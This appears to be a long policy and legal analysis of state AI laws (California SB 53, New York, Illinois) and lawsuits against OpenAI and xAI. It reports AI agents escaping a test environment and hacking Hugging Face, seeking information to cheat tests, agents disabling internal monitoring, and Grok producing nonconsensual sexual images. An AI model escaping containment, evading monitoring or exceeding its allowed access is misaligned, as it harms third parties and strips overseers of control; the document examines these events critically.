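OpenAI publishes a framework, says it complies, and disputes what a few sentences mean. None of this amounts to defiance. California hasn't publicly tested OpenAI's interpretation. The cover page of the California Attorney General's November complaint over the Hugging Face attack doesn't cite SB 53.

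### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The models that carried out the attack had first escaped from a test environment, which seems to be the kind of event an AI safety law should cover. The act's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why the attack didn't meet the threshold.

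| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- |
| Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | An autonomous cyberattack, but no sign of harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
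| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The last category comes closest to covering the incident because it doesn't require any injury, but it excludes behavior in a test designed to provoke deception. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat, which OpenAI's test wasn't designed to provoke. California could have argued that agents that escape a test environment unnoticed are deceiving their developer, and that hundreds of them attacking another company shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but it evidently read the definition more narrowly.

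*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered the law, so a developer could apparently keep such an escape secret without violating SB 53's reporting rule.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls the narrower law a mistake. In 2024 the legislature passed his stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, have an outsider audit them every year and be able to shut them down promptly, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Those duties would have applied before anything went wrong. SB 53 itself became weaker after the industry lobbied against it, according to Winshell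 (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

Wiener is right that SB 53 missed an important incident, but California wouldn't have needed all of SB 1047 to cover it. It would have been enough to add one category of reportable incident, for any model that breaks into someone else's computers without permission. SB 1047's testing and audits might have prevented the attack, which matters more than reporting it, though an auditor could also have overlooked the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

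The 15-day reporting deadline also has a gap, because the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report, and may never discover some incidents.

### Less than an hour of revenue

The September complaint covers three releases. If a court found one violation in each and imposed the maximum every time, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Suppose the company takes in $30 billion a year, a round number for illustration. That is

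$30 billion ÷ 8,760 hours = about $3.4 million an hour,

so it would earn the $3 million back in 53 minutes.

The result depends on OpenAI's revenue and on how a court counts violations. The framework defines tiers in three of its four categories, so a court might find nine violations instead of three.

| Annual revenue | Time to earn $3 million (three violations) | Time to earn $9 million (nine violations) |
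| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million, the law's threshold | 53 hours | 158 hours |
| $20 billion | 79 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| $30 billion | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| $60 billion | 26 minutes | 1.3 hours |

Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion earlier in 2026. At that rate, the company would earn enough to cover a $3 million penalty in a little over an hour. Relative to revenue, the same penalty would be about 60 times as large for a company just above the threshold as for one that takes in $30 billion.

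A small penalty can still work if the law costs little to obey. If OpenAI had already assessed loss of control, it could add a page on it to a system card for far less than $1 million. Even a modest chance of a penalty would make that worthwhile.

The penalty is much too small to deter a violation when following the framework would mean delaying a model. If a new model added 5% to annual revenue of $30 billion, each day's delay would cost $4.1 million, and the maximum penalty for one violation would equal the revenue lost in about six hours. SB 53's fines may be enough to get developers to publish documents, but they can't make a developer hold back a profitable model. An injunction could, and so might the fear that a proven violation would be used against the company in other lawsuits.

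### Is the law meant to deter?

SB 53's defenders answer that the law is mainly a way to learn about a technology that legislators don't yet know how to regulate, and that the penalties are secondary. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them publish evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

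*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation prefers to stop at transparency. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiments and ties regulation to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

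The Midas Project's complaints give this view some support. The group could compare OpenAI's releases with its framework because OpenAI had published both. SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, so the attorney general can now act on a broken promise, as well as journalists reporting it. OpenAI has also had to explain itself in public twice, which may lead it to write its next framework either more carefully or more vaguely.

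There is less evidence about serious incidents, where it would be most useful. The public learned a great deal from the July attack about what AI agents can do, but SB 53 had nothing to do with the attack's disclosure. A law meant to collect evidence should at least collect reports of such events. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want stronger outside evaluation and write that regulation of advanced AI shouldn't end with SB 53.

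SB 53 is weaker on the "verify" half of Ziosi and colleagues' title than on the other half. It gives no official the right to inspect a model or be present when a developer tests it, so the attorney general has to rely on subpoenas. Ziosi and colleagues may be well placed to see such problems, as several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state emergency office. Those moves also give readers a reason to check whether the group's report is too favorable to the companies or the state.

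The public can't yet judge how much evidence the law has produced, because incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. If the first summary contains almost no incidents, readers won't know whether the year was safe or the law defines incidents too narrowly.

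### Why would a company ask for a stronger law?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It said the bill would make every developer explain how it evaluates and reduces risks, which Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, warning Newsom that young companies, unlike large ones, often couldn't absorb the cost of complying with such rules.

OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. It asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger security throughout development. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers a model that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, which closely matches what its own models had done.

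By then OpenAI had supported a national version of the law. In June it proposed that Congress adopt the main rules from SB 53 and from similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. That would apply the rules in every state and give developers one set to follow.

Some suspect that OpenAI wants rules its competitors can't afford. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI-control systems, says more staff, technology and review committees would slow down smaller developers. This could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI says its new safeguards take considerable engineering work and computing power. Kimura's business might gain from stricter rules, so he had little commercial reason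 to criticize them. He also thinks more capable models may need this protection, whatever OpenAI's motives.

SB 53 currently does little to shield large AI companies from competition. A startup that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has no obligations under it, and one that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to write a transparency report. The framework, quarterly summaries and penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The mandatory monitoring that OpenAI proposed would cost more, so legislators would need to decide whether to require it of companies below that revenue threshold. Exempting smaller developers would answer Kimura's objection, but their models can also break out of tests.

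Granting OpenAI's request would also cost the company less than it seems. It had already begun paying for better monitoring after the attack, so a new law would mainly make its competitors do the same. OpenAI therefore has a selfish reason to support the monitoring requirement, but the requirement is sensible, and California could adopt it without giving OpenAI credit. The changes OpenAI asked for concerned monitoring and security, so legislators who want compliance to depend less on companies' goodwill would also need to consider larger penalties and mandatory audits.

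### Audits in California, New York and Illinois

California passed two laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. A developer that passes an audit can use it as evidence if someone later sues over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case. From 2029, AB 1405 requires people who audit AI to register with the state and meet independence standards, Moses reports.

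The governor's office called these the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia. The law firm also describes SB 1119, a new companion-chatbot law that requires independent child-safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm sue. California is therefore willing to require outside audits of AI companies and let private people enforce the rules, but it hasn't applied either approach to catastrophic risk.

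It may do so soon. In September Newsom told state agencies to study mandatory outside verification, auditors stationed inside AI companies, emergency shutdown powers and broader incident reporting. Their recommendations were due on November 16. Moses notes that new legislation would normally not take effect until the January after it passed, unless two thirds of the legislature voted for an earlier date.

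New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same as in California, so it is just as small relative to OpenAI's revenue.

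A shorter deadline helps only if the developer has to report the incident. According to the consultancy KPMG, a critical incident includes access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that deceives its developer. If New York and Illinois apply that definition as California did, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall below their thresholds as well. KPMG also lists a fee, which SB 53 does not include, that charges large developers their share of the cost of running the law. The fee could pay for specialists without taking money from other state programs.

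Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the state's emergency-management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general. Starting in 2028, it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors with access to company records could find out, without a subpoena, whether OpenAI had assessed loss of control or which model Google had released on February 12.

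An audit of whether a company follows its framework can be only as demanding as the framework. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. She points to financial auditing, where companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors apply to them. An independent body sets those rules, and a federal regulator supervises it. No state has created such a body for AI safety, so a company could prepare for its first Illinois audit in 2028 by making its promises vaguer instead of making its models safer.

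## The state lawsuits against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over how the company tests its models, using the state's unfair-competition law and a public-nuisance statute from 1872 rather than SB 53. By then, at least ten other states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and Florida had asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside safeguards. As of early December, there was no public sign that any court had ordered OpenAI to change its practices.

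### California's complaint

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left what should have been an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI announced it on July 21.

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated this and similar incidents, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. On November 16, he sued the company and its controlling nonprofit in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

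California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable because, he says, OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments, knew that the models behaved unpredictably, and tested them without proper supervision. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company's agents also attacked databases of computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records.

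Bonta makes two claims. He says OpenAI violated the unfair-competition law by deceiving people when it assured them that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The law also forbids unfair practices, so the state can challenge the testing itself.

His other claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta argues that it also covers unsafe testing, because the testing could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, remove the danger, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct.

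California doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it relied on these laws, but there are two likely reasons. The state had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies might support an SB 53 claim, but he would have to show that the broken rule was in the safety framework OpenAI had published, and OpenAI has already disputed what its frameworks require.

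The older laws also offer better remedies. Their fines are much smaller per violation, but a judge can forbid the conduct, order OpenAI to fix the danger, and take away its profits.

### Did OpenAI obstruct the investigation?

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation, partly by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says its answers to his subpoenas consisted of public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

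Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI gave the state at least one damaging fact, the number of times it had lost control of its agents, but apparently not the details needed to understand what happened. Large companies rarely hand over everything within six weeks, and OpenAI's lawyers had reason to be careful with records that private plaintiffs would want. However, refusing to describe known incidents would be more serious than responding slowly.

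California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas, but there is no public sign that it did. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the same records, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can penalize a party that hides evidence. It is hard to call OpenAI's resistance defiance unless the company disobeys a judge's order to produce evidence.

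OpenAI has some basis for saying that Bonta singled it out, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. This is a weak legal defense, because competitors' violations don't usually excuse a company's own. Other developers' precautions could still matter if a judge had to decide whether OpenAI's were reasonable.

The lawsuit could also discourage developers from disclosing accidents, because much of the public evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so the company's lawyers may advise it to publish less about the next one. But such reports would do little to protect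 anyone if the states never acted on them.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, made ten claims, including deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and collected children's data without their parents' consent. Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and permanent injunctions.

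Uthmeier also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. He alleges that Altman released GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, without enough safety review. According to the Florida Attorney General, state prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation that spring after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. A personal judgment or a criminal charge could worry an executive more than a fine on the company, although OpenAI might reimburse Altman for some of the cost of a civil case.

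OpenAI moved the lawsuit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). A defendant can generally do this only if the plaintiff could have filed the case there. Florida had tried to prevent the move by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. Florida does accuse OpenAI of violating the federal children's privacy law, but only to show that the company's practices were unfair under Florida law.

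Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and said the company was trying to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). In September the federal court sent the case back to state court. The judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine that treats a state claim as federal when Congress has taken over its subject thoroughly enough.

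That appears to be the only significant ruling so far in any of the states' cases. The loss did OpenAI little harm, since the detour had already delayed Florida by about two months and the company can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. As of early December, there was no public sign of a decision.

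Florida's motion relied heavily on incidents after June. According to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), the motion cited the Hugging Face attack and a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. Most of the cases investigated so far weren't known to have caused real-world harm.

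OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

### Eight states on one day

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's court. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

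The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe and trustworthy when it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that OpenAI made the chatbot flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them talking, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. As further examples of false reassurance, they cite the app's age rating and an allegedly broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

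The eight cases differ. Montana also sued under its privacy law. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is also the subject of California's case. Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values.

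OpenAI answered that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lacked, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

The states could have sued OpenAI jointly in federal court, as many of the attorneys general who sued Meta over young users did in 2023. Florida's experience in the Meta litigation suggests why they didn't. Florida sued Meta separately, using the federal children's privacy law, which generally requires a state to sue where the defendant is located. Its case ended up with the others before a federal judge in California, and Florida failed to get it back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. Each state that sued OpenAI under its own law has a better chance of keeping its case before a local judge, and it can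 settle without the agreement of dozens of other states.

Separate cases also give the states more chances to win. If each of the eight had an independent 20% chance, the probability of at least one victory would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The real figure is probably lower because the complaints are so similar that a flaw in one could defeat several. Still, one victory could affect OpenAI's business far outside that state. If an Iowa judge ordered changes to ChatGPT, the company might find it easier to make them everywhere than to maintain a separate version for Iowa.

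All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says this makes the effort look partisan. Texas, which also has a Republican attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Counting Florida's case, Republicans brought nine of the eleven state cases. But Bonta, a Democrat, also wants a court to change how OpenAI develops models, so the company can't expect either party to leave it alone.

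### What the states have to prove

Deceptive marketing is probably the easiest claim to prove. A state generally has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead ordinary customers, but usually not that any particular customer relied on them. OpenAI can respond that a word like "safe" is too vague to be false, and that nobody expects a chatbot to be perfect. It would have more trouble defending a specific promise, such as constant oversight of its experiments.

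Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. The study undercuts advertisements portraying ChatGPT as reliable, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is dangerous to teenagers. The conversations about suicide and violence are more relevant to safety, though OpenAI will probably argue that they are a tiny fraction of all conversations.

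To collect its $10,000 penalties, Florida must show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The table compares possible total penalties, using round numbers at the low end of the states' allegations of more than 80 losses of control, tens of thousands of Florida users under 13, and millions of Florida users overall.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for each | Total |
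| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: each loss of control | 80 | $2,500 | $200,000 |
| Florida: each user under 13 | 20,000 | $10,000 | $200 million |
| Florida: each user | 2 million | $10,000 | $20 billion |

A $200,000 penalty would mean little to OpenAI, but Bonta could ask for much more by basing the penalty on the number of people who read a misleading statement. A judge is unlikely to order OpenAI to pay $20 billion, but the possibility gives Florida leverage in settlement talks, like the leverage the White Castle workers had in Illinois.

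The negligence and product-defect claims are harder, because Florida must prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a private lawsuit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It will probably make similar arguments against Uthmeier. The gunman chose to shoot, but a jury could still decide that OpenAI should have foreseen that someone would use its product this way.

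California has less trouble with causation, since OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face. But California's nuisance claim is difficult because a public nuisance has to affect the public, and Hugging Face is a single company. Bonta will need to rely on the other incidents and on evidence that worse ones are likely.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. The California decision helps Bonta, who also objects to something OpenAI does itself, whereas the paint and opioid cases concerned products that other people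 used.

### Free speech and immunity for online content

OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. The widow of a man killed at Florida State is already contesting that defense in federal court, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defense is most plausible when a state tries to punish OpenAI for the content of an answer. It is much weaker against a claim of misleading advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and weaker still against a claim of breaking into another company's computers.

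Another possible defense is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what other people post. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so OpenAI would have to argue that the chatbot merely repackages information from others. Even if a court accepted that argument, the law wouldn't protect OpenAI's own statements about its product. The eight states therefore have good reason to focus on what the company promised.

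Private cases may test these defenses first. On the day the eight states sued, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four lawsuits for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. They had already brought about a dozen in California's state courts, which have combined many of them into one proceeding, Bernard and Hendrix report. A ruling for OpenAI in California wouldn't bind a judge in Iowa, but OpenAI's lawyers would cite it.

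### Could a judge stop the testing?

A court could order OpenAI to stop its testing if it found the testing itself unlawful. To get such an order before trial, a state normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs how the order would affect the company and the public.

Florida could argue that no payment would undo an attack on a hospital. OpenAI could answer that an order against it alone would leave its competitors free to run the same tests. The pause OpenAI announced could help Florida by showing that the company can stop training, but it could also help OpenAI argue that no order is necessary.

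A Florida judge may also hesitate to control OpenAI's research because the company is based in San Francisco. Uthmeier could more easily defend an order that restricted what OpenAI offers to children in Florida. Bonta doesn't have this problem because he sued in San Francisco.

Even in San Francisco, a narrow order is more likely than a ban. The judge could require OpenAI to test dangerous models only in properly isolated systems, have people watch the tests, and report escapes to the state within a few days. An outside expert could check the company's compliance for the court, which would give California the kind of inspector that SB 53 doesn't provide. The order would have to be precise, because a court can't fairly punish a company for disobeying an instruction as vague as "test safely".

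Some nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have asked for much more. On November 12, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They also cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

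These groups can't be accused of singling out one company, but their case is harder to win than Bonta's. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property themselves to sue under California's unfair-competition law. An advocacy group may be able to meet that requirement by proving it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem.

The nonprofits would then need to persuade a judge to halt work that the legislature chose to regulate through published frameworks and incident reports. Executives' warnings are useful evidence that the companies know about the danger, but they don't prove that any particular model is likely to cause a catastrophe. A judge might well say that the decision to halt the work belongs to lawmakers.

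### Three years for Meta

The states' litigation against Meta gives some idea of how long these cases could take. Attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, and 42 of them sued in October 2023. About a year later, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. Meta settled in August 2026, almost three years after the states sued.

Published figures for what the states won differ widely. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* puts it at $942 million, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) reports a settlement worth $16.7 billion. The figures may cover different cases or payments. Either way, the states got a large sum from a company that could afford to fight them for years.

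If the cases against OpenAI took as long as the one against Meta, Florida's would end around April 2029 and California's around September 2029. Florida's complaint notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so by 2029 the company will probably have replaced the models at issue many times. A court could still penalize OpenAI for what it did in 2026, but an order to fix GPT-4o would achieve nothing. California's case should remain relevant longer because it concerns how OpenAI tests models, which the company may change less often.

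A nuisance case can take much longer. The California lead-paint lawsuit began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

The states also have to find enough lawyers. The cover page of California's complaint lists eight besides Bonta. If each cost the state $300,000 a year and worked on nothing else for 34 months, the case would cost about $6.8 million. California can afford that, but those eight lawyers couldn't also investigate Google or xAI. The state also needs experts who can question OpenAI's engineers about how they trained and monitored a model.

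Florida's complaint lists the attorney general's senior deputies, three of his staff lawyers, and three lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm. Private firms in such cases often take a share of the money, which could tempt them to favor a large payment over limits on testing, as in the Clearview case. The eight states that sued in October divide the work by sharing lawyers, which makes it practical for a small state such as Montana to sue a company that Florida says is worth more than $850 billion.

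Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI and says lawyers should be considering how a bankruptcy would work. That seems premature, since even $16.7 billion would be only about 2% of OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, though the company would have to pay a judgment in cash and still depends on investors for it. Its planned stock-market listing also gives it a reason to settle before the trials. The states might accept a settlement because they could lose at trial on whether nuisance law covers AI testing, and a loss would make it harder to sue the next developer.

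## xAI against California and Colorado

OpenAI has mostly waited for states to investigate or sue it, while Elon Musk's companies have sometimes sued first. xAI challenged AI laws in California and Colorado before either state had enforced them, and X, Musk's social network, challenged another one in California. But xAI released an image-editing feature for its chatbot, Grok, in December 2025 and answered regulators later. On January 16, 2026, xAI asked a federal judge to block one California law, and on the same day the state's attorney general ordered it to stop breaking several others.

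### The Grok images

Users soon found that Grok would "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images Grok made between Christmas and New Year's. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content, so it must have expected requests for it, though perhaps not for images of real people who hadn't consented.

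The company had some warning, since a coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation of "spicy" Grok in August 2025. After the images spread, Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, urged regulators to act. Former X employees told Business Insider that they had seen Grok generate illegal explicit material. According to a CalMatters article republished by The Mendocino Voice (2026), SB 53 wouldn't have protected them if they had gone to the authorities, because its whistleblower rules cover only people who work on catastrophic risk.

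California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI on January 14. xAI had already restricted image editing to paying subscribers, and late that day it announced limits for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter. He told the company to stop making, or helping others make, sexual images of minors or of people who hadn't consented, and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking. He wrote that he appreciated the recent changes but that their effect was unclear.

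Bonta relied partly on AB 621, which had strengthened the state's law on pornographic deepfakes two weeks earlier. Prosecutors can use it against a company that recklessly helps distribute such images, without having to prove that anyone suffered harm. A website that doesn't comply within 30 days risks a penalty of $25,000 per violation, The Mendocino Voice reported. Victims' lawyers often struggle to prove that anyone distributed an image, since it may exist only on one person's tablet. Many of Grok's images appeared publicly on X, so California could collect evidence of distribution much more easily than evidence of how OpenAI tests its models.

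In February Bonta said xAI had deflected responsibility and was still letting paying subscribers make some sexualized content, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His office was talking to the company and wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped. Pornography of consenting or fictional adults is generally legal, so Bonta's remark doesn't show that xAI was ignoring his letter. By early December there was no public sign that California had sued xAI over the images or reached a settlement.

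Private plaintiffs moved faster, filing a class action in a California federal court one week after the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, ten months after California's letter. Both filed under their consumer-protection laws and named SpaceX, X and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to promote a lagging product. He says their published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "girl" didn't necessarily mean a child.

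Jones also alleges that X misled the public in January about the new limits. He says people could still make nonconsensual images through Grok's separate app and website, and that users openly shared ways around the restrictions while the companies did little. The company told Rankin that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports such users to the police.

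If Jones is right, xAI kept providing something that California had ordered it to stop providing. Whether that was defiance depends on what the company knew. A developer that closes one loophole and overlooks another isn't defying anyone, but the oversight is harder to excuse when users are discussing the loophole publicly on the company's own social network.

### Why xAI changed Grok

xAI announced the restrictions two days before California's letter, so the letter can't have caused them. Bonta's investigation might have contributed, since he announced it the same day as the restrictions. But by then Governor Gavin Newsom had called for an investigation, Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans, and regulators in India and the European Union had objected. No one outside the company can tell which of these mattered most.

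A national government can have internet providers block a website within days, but an American state has no comparable power and would normally need a court order against the company. Foreign regulators therefore had a quicker remedy than Bonta did, even though xAI is headquartered in California.

Apple and Google could also have acted without a court. Lawmakers and advocates asked them to remove Grok from their app stores, where downloads were rising. The stores could have blocked access to the app, much as Airbnb had to check its hosts' registrations in New York. But no legal order required the two companies to remove Grok, and it evidently remained available, since Jones says people continued to make the images with it.

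The restriction to paying users, in Virginia's words, "simply made that generation profitable." It may also have discouraged some users, because giving payment details would have made them easier to identify.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. If 10,000 of the images in the analysis Bonta cited were unlawful and a court counted each one as a violation, the penalty would be $25 million at Virginia's rate and $250 million at California's rate of $25,000 under AB 621. The actual penalty could be much lower, because images of people in minimal clothing aren't always illegal and Virginia may be able to count only violations connected to the state. It could also be much higher, because the analysis covered a single week. Jones has also asked for an injunction and for any profits the companies made from the violations.

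### Three suits against state laws

X and xAI filed pre-enforcement suits against laws they disliked. Under Supreme Court decisions that xAI cites in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado, a company can challenge a law without breaking it, but must show that the law arguably covers what it does and that it has good reason to fear enforcement. Without such suits, the company would have to obey a law that might be unconstitutional or break it and risk penalties. Colorado's maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, so a developer whose model had unlawfully screened 1,000 job applications could have owed $20 million if a court counted each application as a separate violation.

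| Law | What it requires | Main objections | Result so far |
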